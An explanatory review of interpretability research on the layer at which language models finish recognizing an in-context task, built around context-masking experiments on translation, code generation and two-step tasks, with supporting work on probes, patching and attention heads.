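# Layer depth at which language models finish recognizing an in-context task

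## What it means to recognize a task from examples, and how depth is measured

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to do a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given two English sentences with their French translations and then a third English sentence, a model will usually translate the third without being told to. It has to work out which task the examples illustrate (task recognition) and apply that task to the new sentence (task execution). The model computes in a sequence of layers, and since 2023 researchers have tried to find out at which layer task recognition ends. Several of their experiments suggest that it ends in the middle layers for translation and similar tasks. In other tasks, late layers still take in information from the examples.

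### A prompt and the model that processes it

Take this prompt, a single line of text:

`Q: The shop is closed. A: Le magasin est fermé. Q: My sister is reading. A: Ma sœur lit. Q: The train is late. A:`

The two translated pairs are the demonstrations. "The train is late." is the query, and the model should continue after the last "A:" with something like "Le train est en retard." The context consists of the demonstrations and any instruction, such as "Translate from English to French", but not the query.

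The format comes from *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* by Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), who usually gave five demonstrations. They chose the neutral markers "Q:" and "A:" because, in an earlier trial, labels like "English:" and "French:" were enough for strong models to translate without instructions or examples. With neutral markers and no instructions, a model can identify the task only from the demonstrations.

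The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a series of layers, 32 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 96 in OpenAI's GPT-3. This design is called the transformer, and the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes it as the standard architecture for large language models. Each token position has its own running vector, and every layer adds its results to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The internal state at a given position and depth is the content of the stream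 at that position after that layer.

A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the equations. For attention, the layer computes a query vector, a key and a value from the state at each position. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query in the prompt; the two fields of usage happen to collide.) The key advertises what kind of information a position holds, and the value is what other positions receive from it. The weight that position i places on position j is

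a(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of [ q(i) · k(j) / √d ],

where d is the length of the key vectors and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Position i then collects the values of the earlier positions, and its own, in proportion to these weights. The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask: a token can draw on itself and on what came before it, never on what comes after. Each layer runs many such operations in parallel, with separate weights for each, and these are the attention heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 per layer. Their outputs go into the residual stream, after which the feed-forward block transforms the result. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h(i, l) for the state at position i after layer l, the whole layer is

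m(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + Attention[ h(1, l−1), …, h(i, l−1) ]

h(i, l) = m(i, l) + FeedForward[ m(i, l) ].

Because of the causal mask, no token's state depends on later tokens, so the keys and values of the demonstrations stay fixed while the model writes its answer. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in the key-value cache. It fills this cache during prefill, when it processes the prompt, and reads from it during decoding, when it generates the answer token by token.

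### Why the demonstrations can reach the answer only through attention

In the two equations for a layer, only the attention term contains more than one position. The feed-forward block, the rescaling and the additions all work on one position at a time. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a model with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one because nothing in it moves information between tokens. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result in *Sightline*, that a small change to one stretch of a prompt can affect the output, to first order, only along a chain of attention links. They checked the proof in the proof language Lean. Hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information between positions.

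In the French prompt, the last "A:" enters the first layer as the same vector it would be in a prompt about arithmetic or film reviews, apart from any positional encoding. Any information about French that it later contains arrived through attention. Some may have come directly from "Le magasin est fermé", and some through an intermediate token such as the second "A:". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head can draw only on earlier tokens' states at its own depth. If useful information is first computed at the demonstration tokens in layer 20, no other position can read it before layer 21, and any position that needs it sooner has to compute it separately.

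The transfer also has to happen again for every token of the answer. After the model produces "Le" and "train", each becomes a new position that starts with only that token's vector. The lower layers at that position must then add the information needed, either from the demonstrations or from positions that already hold it.

Suppose an experimenter blocks all attention to the demonstrations from layer 15 to the top. Positions after the demonstrations keep the information they received in layers 1 to 14 but get nothing more from the demonstrations. If the model still produces the correct French, the first 14 layers carried enough information to do the task. An experiment can therefore find the layer by which this happens.

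### Three meanings of "recognized"

Researchers have used different tests for whether a model has recognized a task by a given layer, and these tests may identify different layers.

One test is whether the task can be decoded from a state. An experimenter collects states from prompts for several tasks and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the task from the state alone. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) measured a similar property, how well intermediate states separate one task from another, and found that it predicts how well models perform the tasks. But a probe can find information that the model has no use for. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports probes that reliably recovered linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties for their task. In the French prompt, a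 probe on the tokens of "Le magasin est fermé" could detect French at the first layer because the words are French, whether or not the model has recognized the task.

A more demanding test is whether a state is enough to make the model do the task. The experimenter takes a state from a run with demonstrations and puts it into a run without them, a procedure called patching. If the model then does the task, the state was sufficient. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) call such a state a task vector in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*.

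Sia and colleagues instead measure the layer from which the model can do without the context. They mask the context from a chosen layer upward, and the earliest layer at which performance stays close to normal is the task recognition point. They score the quality of the output, and they note that a model might recognize translation and still translate badly. The test shows only that the later layers do not need the context. Those layers may still attend to it in an ordinary run, when nothing is masked.

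Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. A single state might be enough to trigger translation even though the model, when run without intervention, still uses the demonstrations for punctuation or tone. Or the model might not need the context from layer 15 onward even though no single state is enough, because the information is spread over several positions after the context.

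In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) tested the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on eight simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals, repeating it or giving its antonym, with five demonstrations per prompt. A probe on the last demonstration token identified the task every time by layer 4. On the first query token, probe accuracy was 62.5% at layer 4 and peaked at 83% at layer 12. They then replaced the states of all demonstration tokens with average states from another task's prompts. At layer 8, this switched the model to the other task in 96% of trials for one pair of tasks. The effect fell sharply by layer 12 and almost vanished by layer 16. They also added random noise to the state of the first query token, which cut accuracy by 53 to 100% in layers 0 to 14 and by at most 7% from layer 16 on. Recognition in this model could therefore be placed at layer 4,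 8, 12 or 16, depending on the test.

These numbers need some care. The 96% belongs to an unusually cooperative pair; over all 56 ordered pairs the average was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. The layers they list for this kind of replacement are 8, 12, 14 and 16, so the best one is also the shallowest, and an even earlier layer might have done as well. The noise test disturbs the query and leaves the context alone, which makes it at best indirect evidence about when the context stops mattering. The clearest result is the failure in the paper's title. Replacing the state of the last demonstration token alone never switched the task, at any layer, although the probe read the task from that same position perfectly. The task was decodable there and the state was not sufficient. (This does not contradict Hendel and colleagues, who took their task vectors from the symbol at the very end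 of the prompt, a position Cheng and Zhang did not try.)

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a larger gap in depth, but this one is between the layers where an intervention works best and the layers where the correct answer becomes readable. Nadaf took the average state at the end of prompts with demonstrations, subtracted the average from prompts without any, and added the difference to the last position of new prompts. In models with 32 and 42 layers, this worked best at layers 2 to 8. When Nadaf applied the model's own output step to intermediate states, the correct answer became readable only at layers 28 to 32. The answer is the product of executing the task, so its late appearance doesn't show that the model recognizes the task late.

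### Recognizing a known task and learning a new one

All of this assumes that the model already knows how to do the task and only needs to identify it. That is plausible for French, which a model cannot learn from five sentences, but less so when the prompt sets up a rule the model has never seen. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, drew the distinction that most later work uses. In their sense, task recognition means identifying the task from the inputs and outputs without information about which output goes with which input, and then relying on what the model learned in training. Task learning means picking up a new input-output mapping from the pairs.

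If the French halves of the running prompt are shuffled so that "The shop is closed." stands next to "Ma sœur lit.", a reader can still see that the inputs are English and the outputs are French. Recognition in Pan and colleagues' sense requires only that. If the right-hand sides were words of an invented code, the reader would have to rely entirely on the correct pairing.

Pan and colleagues separated recognizing a task from learning its input-label mapping by changing the labels in 16 classification datasets and testing GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on them. Both abilities can help when the labels are correct. When labels are drawn at random from the usual set, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, the examples give no information about which label fits which input, so the model can only rely on recognizing the task. When the classes are renamed as arbitrary numbers, letters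 or symbols and the instructions are removed, the model has to learn the mapping from the examples.

With random labels, accuracy was well above chance and roughly the same at every model size and number of examples. Given eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters) beat guessing by about ten points. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose steeply with model size and number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with the real ones. The study covers only classification, and Pan and colleagues concede that the two abilities may overlap, since a model might handle a "new" mapping by relating it to concepts from training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, that the two abilities compete during training and that stronger competition was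 associated with worse in-context learning.

The distinction between recognizing a task and learning one matters for depth. To translate, the model may need little more at the answer position than an indication of which existing ability to use. To apply an invented code, it needs the content of the example pairs, so it would probably keep drawing on them through more layers. Sia and colleagues say they study recognition, not learning, and chose translation and code generation partly for that reason.

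Papers also define "recognition" differently. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) define recognition as identifying the set of possible labels, and learning as mapping a text to the right one. On a film-review dataset, they found the heads for recognition deeper in the model than the heads for learning. Identifying "positive or negative" as the possible answers is narrower than working out from the context which task is wanted, so this result does not necessarily contradict the view that models recognize a task before executing it.

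### Layer number and relative depth

Models have different numbers of layers, so the same layer number can fall at different points in the computation. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers, puts models on a common scale. When Cheng and Zhang replaced demonstration states, the replacement worked best at layer 8 in the 28-layer Llama model and at layer 5 in a smaller one with 16 layers. The relative depths are nearly the same, at 8/28 = 0.29 and 5/16 = 0.31.

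Hendel and colleagues found that task vectors worked best at a similar absolute layer in LLaMA models with different numbers of layers, so the relative depths differed. Layer 14, for example, is at a relative depth of 0.44 in a 32-layer model and 0.23 in a 60-layer model. Nobody has shown that either scale is right in general, so it is worth having both the layer number and the relative depth.

Some authors also number layers from 0 and others from 1, while *Look Before You Leap* (2023) uses a scale from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last. If an experiment masks the context "from layer 15", layer 14 is the last layer with access to it. An error of one layer changes the relative depth by 0.03 in a 32-layer model. The choice of test matters far more. In Cheng and Zhang's 28-layer model, different tests give layers 4 and 16, which are relative depths of 0.14 and 0.57.

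## Hiding the examples from later layers: translation and code generation

If the middle layers finish task recognition, the layers above them should not need the examples. Sia and colleagues tested this by hiding the examples from the upper layers and scoring the translations and programs the models produced. Their paper has two versions. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) posted the first in March. It covers only translation and tests two 7-billion-parameter Llama models and the older open models GPT-Neo 2.7B and BLOOM 3B. The version for the NeurIPS conference uses Llama 3.1 8B instead and adds code generation. Both versions report the same main result, but some layer numbers differ.

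### How the mask works

Layer-from context masking changes one term in the attention formula. Let u be the set of tokens to hide and ℓ the layer where the hiding starts. Below layer ℓ, attention works as usual. From layer ℓ to the last layer, the weight that position i places on position j becomes

a(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of [ q(i) · k(j) / √d + m(j) ],

where m(j) is 0 for a visible token and −∞ for a token in u. The softmax exponentiates each score before normalizing, so a score of −∞ gives a weight of zero. (The code uses the most negative number the computer's format can hold, which has the same effect.) The weights on the visible tokens grow to fill the gap, because they still have to sum to one.

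In the French prompt, with the two translated pairs in u and ℓ set to 15, later positions can still attend at every layer to "The train is late.", the markers around it and the part of the answer already written. Each new word of the answer can also attend to the pairs in layers 1 to 14. The mask therefore limits how deep in the network any position can read the examples, rather than deleting them after a first reading.

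Sia and colleagues moved ℓ up one layer at a time, from the first layer to the last, and scored the output at each setting. Setting ℓ = 1 is equivalent to removing the examples, while setting ℓ to the last layer hides them from that layer only. Performance plotted against ℓ levels off at the task recognition point.

They drew these curves under five conditions. In the first, the prompt has examples but no instruction, and the mask hides the examples. The second adds an instruction such as "Translate French to English:" and leaves it visible while hiding the examples. The third hides both the instruction and the examples. The last two are controls, one hiding only the query and the other hiding the entire input, so that the upper layers can attend only to text the model has generated.

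Sia and colleagues tested translation, mostly between English and French in both directions, on FLORES, a collection of the same sentences in many languages. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how much a translation's words and phrases overlap with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. For code they used HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and scored the model by Pass@1, the share of problems for which its first program works. HumanEval has no training set, so they took the prompt examples from another collection of basic Python problems. Results depend on which examples the model sees and in what order, so they repeated every run with five random sets of five examples.

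### Where the translation curves level off

In every model, translation quality reached its maximum well before the last layer. Above that point, access to the examples improved translation little or not at all. English–Portuguese gave nearly the same curves as English–French.

| Model | Layers | Task | Plateau begins at layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | English–French | about 25 | 0.78 |
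| BLOOM 3B | 30 | English–French | 15–20 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Llama 7B and its chat version | 32 | into French | about 18 | 0.56 |
| Llama 7B and its chat version | 32 | into English | about 14 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version | 32 | into French | about 16 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version | 32 | into English | about 13 | 0.41 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 30 | Python programs | 19 | 0.63 |
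| StarCoder2 7B | see below | Python programs | 20–23 | about 0.7 |

"Middle layers" is a fair description of BLOOM and the Llama models, but it is less accurate for GPT-Neo, which needs the examples for more than three quarters of its depth. Layer count does not explain the difference, since GPT-Neo has as many layers as the Llama models. Size does not explain it in any simple way either, since BLOOM is about as large as GPT-Neo and levels off much earlier. Sia and colleagues say they cannot trace the differences to any easily observable property of the models, and they offer no theory of why the plateau exists.

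The models stopped needing the examples at an earlier layer when translating into English than out of it. Sia and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of English in the training data, and later work supports them. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) used FLORES sentences, the same neutral markers and five examples to find the attention heads that matter for translation. They then switched off the 1% of heads most important for the choice of language in Google's Gemma 3 12B and gave it an explicit instruction to translate. The model still wrote English when translating into English, but when translating out of it, the model could no longer stay in the target language and mixed several languages within a sentence. If English is the default, the examples contribute less when the answer should be in English, so the model may need fewer layers to process them.

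The paper gives slightly different layer numbers for Llama's plateau in different places. One passage gives layers 13 to 15, another gives layer 16 for French and 13 for English, and the estimate of how much computation masking could save uses layer 14 for French. The passage with the 13 to 15 range has the same wording in the March version, although the Llama models changed between the two versions. That range did not fit the March results well either, since the plateau for French was at layer 18. The figures for each translation direction are therefore the better guide, and an uncertainty of two or three layers seems reasonable for all of them.

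### Critical layers and the three phases

The curves rise unevenly. For Llama 3.1, BLEU goes from almost zero to almost the full score within a few layers. Sia and colleagues call the layers in this stretch critical layers, and the jumps there account for more than 80% of a model's ceiling performance. In the March version, they report jumps of over 20 BLEU points. When they fine-tuned single layers in a separate experiment, the most responsive ones were at or just before this stretch.

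Sia and colleagues divide the curve into three phases. When the examples are hidden from an early layer onward, moving the cut up a layer changes little and the score stays near zero. In the middle layers, each additional layer with access to the examples raises the score a lot. Higher up, more access adds almost nothing. They interpret these phases, in order, as the context having no influence yet, the model locating the task, and the model having fully recognized it.

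The curve does not fully support the first of these interpretations. If the score is near zero with the cut at layer 8, the positions after the examples have not yet collected enough information to translate. The lower layers may still have done necessary work at the example tokens, such as joining pieces of words or relating an answer to its question. This is consistent with Cheng and Zhang's probe, which detected the task at the last demonstration token by layer 4. Masking cannot detect this work because it only measures what has reached the tokens outside the mask.

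### Code generation and the missing step

Sia and colleagues added code generation to test whether the recognition point exists outside translation. StarCoder2, a family of programming models, shows a similar curve, with the plateau at layer 19 in the 3-billion-parameter model and at layers 20 to 23 in the 7-billion-parameter one. They list 30 layers for StarCoder2 without saying for which size, so the relative depth of the larger model is approximate. The plateau is deeper than Llama's on translation, but both the model and the task differ, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

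Llama 2, which is poor at HumanEval, gave a different curve. Its score rose only gradually, with no distinct step, as more layers were given access to the examples. Sia and colleagues conclude that a sharp rise does not appear for tasks a model cannot do fluently. A step is also hard to see when a model solves few problems, because there is little range between failure and its best score. Alternatively, Llama 2 may use the example programs for more than identifying the task, perhaps by imitating their structure, in which case each extra layer of access could help a little.

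Code is also a weaker test of recognition than translation. StarCoder2 did well with the examples hidden as long as it could see the instruction "Write a program for the following task:". Sia and colleagues found that the instruction and the problem description were enough to get it to write Python, which it strongly tends to do anyway, so it had little left to identify from the examples. The evidence for a recognition point in code comes from the runs where the instruction was absent or hidden.

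### Hiding the query instead of the examples

The two controls are evidence against the possibility that the upper layers hardly use attention. If that were the case, hiding anything from them would be harmless, which would explain the plateau.

When the mask covered the query, Llama 3.1's performance began to recover only if masking started at a much later layer. It then rose slowly, often levelling off just a few layers before the end. In the March version, Sia and colleagues hid the whole input during translation into French, and GPT-Neo and Llama 7B never regained their unmasked scores, whichever layer the masking started from. With only the context hidden, scores began to improve when masking started as early as layer 10, and they reached the unmasked level at a much earlier layer. The newer Llama 3.1 can also do without the query from a point near its final layer, but this effect is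 much weaker in GPT-Neo, BLOOM and StarCoder2.

So for much of the upper half, the models still need to attend to the input but not to the context. This may be because the task stays the same for the entire answer, while the relevant part of the source sentence changes from word to word. For example, a model may have to find "train" in the source sentence and, a moment later, "late" in order to write "retard".

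In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler task, retrieving a particular word from the prompt. They gave the 36-layer Qwen3-8B short prompts that, for example, mention a friend called Einstein and ask for the friend's name. They then allowed only a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers to read the name. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of its layers, but it did when the window was in the second half. The largest contributions came from a group of layers around layer 20 and another near the end. Copying a name is easier than translating a sentence, but both require the model to take specific content from the prompt, and Qwen3-8B does this in its later layers.

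In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) observed a similar order without masking. They used gradients to estimate which tokens influence which others at each depth, on tasks such as giving the next letter of the alphabet. The strongest links were within the examples in shallow layers, led to the last token of the prompt in intermediate layers, and connected the query with that last token in deep layers.

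### Instructions, instruction tuning and the number of examples

GPT-Neo and BLOOM scored near zero when they had an instruction and no examples, but the instruction helped once they had partly processed examples. When Sia and colleagues hid the examples from a middle layer upward, both models could lose access to them at an earlier layer and still reach their normal score if the instruction stayed visible. When the instruction was masked along with the examples, the scores across layers looked much like those for prompts without an instruction. Partial information from the examples seems to have made the instruction usable.

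Instruction tuning, additional training that makes a model better at following requests, did not noticeably move the plateau. Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version levelled off at about the same layers. Below the plateau, the tuned version did better only when it could see the instruction.

The number of examples made little difference to depth either. In GPT-Neo and BLOOM, it changed the scores around the middle of the curve, but the plateau began at the same layer. Lasnier and colleagues found something similar in newer models, where the same few heads stood out with one example as with twenty. This fits a task that the model only has to recognize, because one translated pair already shows that the answers are in French and further pairs mostly repeat it. It would be more surprising if the model had to learn the task from the examples, since each new pair could then add information.

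### Removing one layer's attention at a time

To check whether the critical layers matter in themselves, Sia and colleagues switched off all the attention heads in each layer in turn, so that the layer's feed-forward block worked directly on the output of the layer below. They did this with and without examples and instructions.

In Llama 7B, removing attention around layers 15 to 18 hurt translation into French most, and most of the steep rise had also occurred there. In GPT-Neo, the sensitive layers were about 10 to 15. BLOOM was more robust, and with five examples it lost very little at any layer. Removing attention from a single later layer left scores close to normal, starting at about layer 15 in GPT-Neo, layer 20 in Llama and layer 26 in BLOOM.

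Sia and colleagues argue that the overlap supports their account of the critical layers. The overlap is suggestive, but removing a layer's attention stops that layer from reading the query and the answer generated so far, as well as the examples, and losing any of these could lower BLEU. For example, they found that removing attention in layers 4 to 8 of GPT-Neo hurt translation with no examples but not with five, and concluded that these layers are not involved in processing the examples.

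In GPT-Neo, removing attention from any single layer from 15 up does little damage, but hiding the examples from all of those layers does cause damage, as shown by the masking curve, which plateaus only around layer 25. Several layers between 15 and 24 probably take similar information from the examples, so the model can do without any one of them but not the whole group.

The March version also prints some of the translations, and these help to explain what a change in average BLEU means. For a sentence about how birds still resemble dinosaurs, GPT-Neo produced good French after the removal of most single layers, with BLEU scores as high as 88. When the removed layer was 10, 11, 14, 15 or 20, it copied the English sentence instead and scored 2.7. Without attention in layer 13, it wrote fluent French that began correctly and then ended by saying that there are many things "I don't understand".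 It had the right language and the wrong meaning. (These outputs came from prompts with an instruction and no examples. GPT-Neo scored near zero on such prompts with the neutral markers, so these runs probably used more explicit ones.)

BLOOM failed in a similar all-or-nothing way. When removing a middle layer lowered its average score in the setting without examples, around 40 to 50% of the test sentences scored below 5 BLEU because the model had not translated them at all. If the masking curves have the same cause, they rise steeply mostly because more sentences switch from failure to success, and average BLEU indicates recognition better than a measure of translation quality normally would.

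### How many heads translation needs

Sia and colleagues also looked for specialized attention heads. They attached an adjustable gate g to each head in GPT-Neo and BLOOM, so that the output v of the head became g · v, and trained the gates to keep translation good while closing as many as possible. The quantity to minimize was

translation loss + λ × (number of open gates),

with λ = 0.01. A count has no gradient, so they used a smooth random approximation to it during training. The training text was 10,000 lines of English–French proceedings from the European Parliament, and the test was again FLORES.

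Only about 10% of the heads closed. In GPT-Neo most of these were in the later layers, and in BLOOM they were spread across the model. Translation with the remaining heads was almost as good as with the full set. With five examples, BLEU fell from 24.3 to 24.1 into French, and from 25.9 to 25.8 into Portuguese, which was not used in the training. Researchers had pruned up to 90% of the heads in older systems trained specifically for translation. Sia and colleagues concluded that general language models have no small set of specialized translation heads, and that the attention to the context is redundant rather than the heads themselves.

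Lasnier and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In Gemma 3 12B, they found that only 5 to 10 heads stood out, less than 1% of the total, and that switching off 1% of the heads did serious damage. But the two experiments measure different things. The gates measure how many heads a model can lose and still translate, so the heads it must keep include those it needs to parse an English sentence or make a French adjective agree. Lasnier and colleagues compared normal prompts with prompts whose examples had answers in assorted languages, or in the right language with the wrong meaning. Heads that do general linguistic work behave much the same in both, so only the heads carrying the task stand out. A model might well need 90% of its heads to translate but only 1% to recognize that translation is the task. The 10% figure also depends on the pruning method and on λ, and Sia and colleagues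 themselves call the question of how much one can prune slightly ill-formed.

Lasnier and colleagues also give some evidence about depth in passing. They applied their method to Llama 2 7B on English-to-Chinese translation and compared the heads they found most important with those from two earlier studies. Of the eight heads they list as matches, seven lie in layers 9 to 16 and one in layer 30. The March version's curves for Llama 7B rise in roughly the same region as those seven.

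### What a plateau can establish

A plateau doesn't show whether the upper layers still read the examples when nothing is masked. Researchers can test this by leaving the tokens visible and changing what they contain. In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) did this with instructions. One of their prompts lists two facts, such as "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and asks for the value of one field. They replaced the internal state of the word "glyph" at a single layer with the state of "fruit" from a matching prompt, and recorded how often the answer changed from "sigma" to "orange". In three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the replacement often changed the answer in the early layers but hardly ever did after a certain depth. If the later layers had still relied on that word, the false information should have affected the answer,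 so the models seem to have stopped using the word by then.

Cheng and Zhang found that replacing demonstration states had almost no effect by layer 16 of 28, which suggests the same for worked examples of simple word tasks. Neither experiment involved translating whole sentences. Pola and Balasubramanian also changed only the keyword, so later layers might still have taken the instruction from other tokens that had received it in earlier layers.

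Masking can also make recognition look later than it is. The mask acts before the softmax, so the attention that would have gone to the examples moves to other tokens. Many heads normally place unneeded attention on the first token of a prompt. If the mask covers that token, these heads must place it elsewhere and may add irrelevant information to the stream. He and colleagues avoided this problem in some of their tests by setting weights to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged. With Sia and colleagues' mask, some of the loss just below the plateau could come from this disturbance rather than from missing information.

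### Reading a layer off a curve

Sia and colleagues had no formal rule for where a plateau starts. They judged it from the graphs, and on a curve that flattens gradually the answer depends on how strict one is. Here is an invented example. A model has an unmasked BLEU of 40, and its score is zero for all cuts up to layer 11:

| Examples hidden from layer | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 and above |
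|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 10 | 30 | 36 | 38 | 39.5 | 40 |

The recognition point is layer 14 if the threshold is 90% of the unmasked score, layer 15 if it is 95%, and layer 16 if it is 98%. Such differences could explain much of the spread in the paper's figures for Llama 3.1.

Pola and Balasubramanian used an explicit rule for their own curves. They fitted a step function, with one average value before the break and another after it, and chose the break that minimized the total squared error:

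Σ over l ≤ s of (f(l) − μ₁)² + Σ over l > s of (f(l) − μ₂)².

Here f(l) is the measured value at layer l, s is the last layer before the break, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of f before and after the break. Each side must contain at least two layers. For the invented 32-layer curve, this rule gives s = 12. The rule is reproducible, but it finds where the curve jumps, while the task recognition point is supposed to be where the curve has finished rising. A fixed threshold, such as 95% of the unmasked score, would be closer to what Sia and colleagues mean. They could also have applied it separately to each of their five sets of examples to show how much the layer varies.

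### Other tasks and the choice of examples

Sia and colleagues expect their broad findings to generalize to other tasks, but the design of their translation test gives some reason for caution. They drew the examples at random, so they usually have little to do with the sentence to be translated and offer little beyond the task and the general style of the collection. If the examples instead set the translation of a technical term, the model would need that translation when it reached the term. It might then have to read the examples in later layers, as it does the query.

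Later layers do read the examples when the answer has to come from them. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, labeled two classes of sentence with invented words such as "foo" and "bar" and found that attention heads in layers 21 to 29 of the 36-layer Qwen3-4B copied the right label from the examples.

### Larger and newer models

The largest model Sia and colleagues tested has 8 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the translation test on models from 2025 or 2026. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reuses the mask, but on tasks that combine two steps. The study closest in models and task is by Lasnier and colleagues, who examined translation between English and ten other languages in Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 (up to 27 billion parameters). They found a small set of important heads in each family, but they did not hide the examples by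 layer, so their results don't show where the models finish recognizing the task.

Other measurements also point to the middle of the network. Jiang and colleagues recorded the state of the last prompt token for many prompts from each of several tasks, then divided the variation within a task by the squared distance between tasks. A low ratio means that prompts for the same task have similar states and that different tasks are easy to tell apart. In Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and DeepSeek-Coder, the ratio fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones. It was lowest at the layer where a task vector worked best. The tasks were simple operations on letters and lists with 15 examples each, so the result supports the general pattern but not any particular layer for translation.

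Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested three 32-layer models on questions about capital cities. They stopped updating the states of all earlier tokens from a chosen layer upward, so that later layers could only read an older copy. Accuracy stayed close to normal when they did this from about layer 15 or later. Replacing the states with noise was harmless only in about the top 30% of layers. The older copies therefore still contained something the upper layers could use, which again suggests that models need access to the question for more layers than they need to keep processing it.

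For larger models, the best available evidence is indirect. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems and skipped one layer at a time, but only for the earlier part of the text. They then measured how much the computation changed for the tokens that followed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a clear effect, while skipping one in the second half had almost none, apart from a few layers at the very top. The upper layers' output at earlier positions therefore matters little to later ones. This experiment differs from masking because the later tokens could still attend to the earlier positions and use the lower layers' output there.

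Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps between the layers of a shallower Qwen model and those of a deeper one, and the best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. If that holds for task recognition in Llama too, the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B should be able to translate with the examples hidden from roughly layers 33 to 40 onward. Applying Sia and colleagues' mask to that model could test this directly.

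## Cutting late layers off from the prompt in two-step tasks, question answering and arithmetic

The translation results suggest that most models finish recognizing the task in their middle layers or somewhat later. Other tasks may differ, and recognition need not end at a single layer. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* applied the same mask to two-step tasks and found that models cut off from the examples at some depths still did one step but left out the other. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz interfered with the whole prompt, including the query, on tasks with very little to recognize. They found a similar transition, so the plateau in translation may not be specific to task recognition.

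### An antonym with a capital letter

One of the two-step tasks asks for the opposite of a word, capitalized. The demonstrations show only finished pairs, such as "good" and "Bad", so the model has to work out both steps from them. For "fast", the right answer is "Slow". A model that has recognized only the antonym step should answer "slow", and one that has recognized only the capitalization step should answer "Fast". Unlike a low BLEU score, these wrong answers can show which step the model has recognized.

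The researchers built 15 such tasks. Some combine recalling a fact with a change of case, such as giving a country's capital in lower case. Others combine recalling a fact with translation, such as naming the country of a landmark in French. The rest begin with a choice from a list, such as picking the last of three countries and then giving its capital. The researchers ran 500 prompts per task, each with five demonstrations, with five random seeds on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each layer in turn, they hid the demonstrations from that layer and all later ones, then counted both the final answers and the half-finished ones.

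If a model recognized the whole task at once, its answers would go straight from useless to "Slow" as the mask moved up. Instead, half-finished answers became common first and then gave way to complete ones. Plotted together, the falling curve and the rising curve form an X. These invented numbers show how to read such a plot for a model that answers "Slow" 90% of the time when nothing is masked:

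| Examples hidden from layer | 10 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "slow" (%) | 5 | 60 | 70 | 45 | 10 | 2 |
| Answers "Slow" (%) | 0 | 2 | 12 | 40 | 78 | 88 |
| Either (%) | 5 | 62 | 82 | 85 | 88 | 90 |

The bottom row counts every answer that contains the right antonym. The antonym step reaches the threshold of 90% of the unmasked score at layer 15, its recognition point. The middle row reaches the same threshold only at layer 21, so the model needs access to the examples for six more layers to produce the capital letter.

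A curve that scores only complete answers would show the plateau at layer 21 but not the earlier one. In general, such a curve levels off only at the layer where the model has recognized every subtask. This may apply to translation too, since a model has to recognize both that it should translate and which language it should use. In experiments by Sia and colleagues, the Llama models needed the examples for about three more layers when translating into French than into English, as one would expect if they write English by default and hardly have to recognize the target language.

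The X shape has at least two other possible explanations. A model may gather evidence about both steps over the same layers but need more of it to override its tendency to write ordinary words in lower case, which would mean one gradual process with two thresholds. Or the masked model may have recognized both steps but failed to combine them. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that this kind of failure is common even without a mask. When they gave Llama 3 3B ten examples per prompt, it failed at the combination on 20 to 100% of the inputs for which it could do each step separately, depending on the task.

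### Moving a two-step state into a one-step prompt

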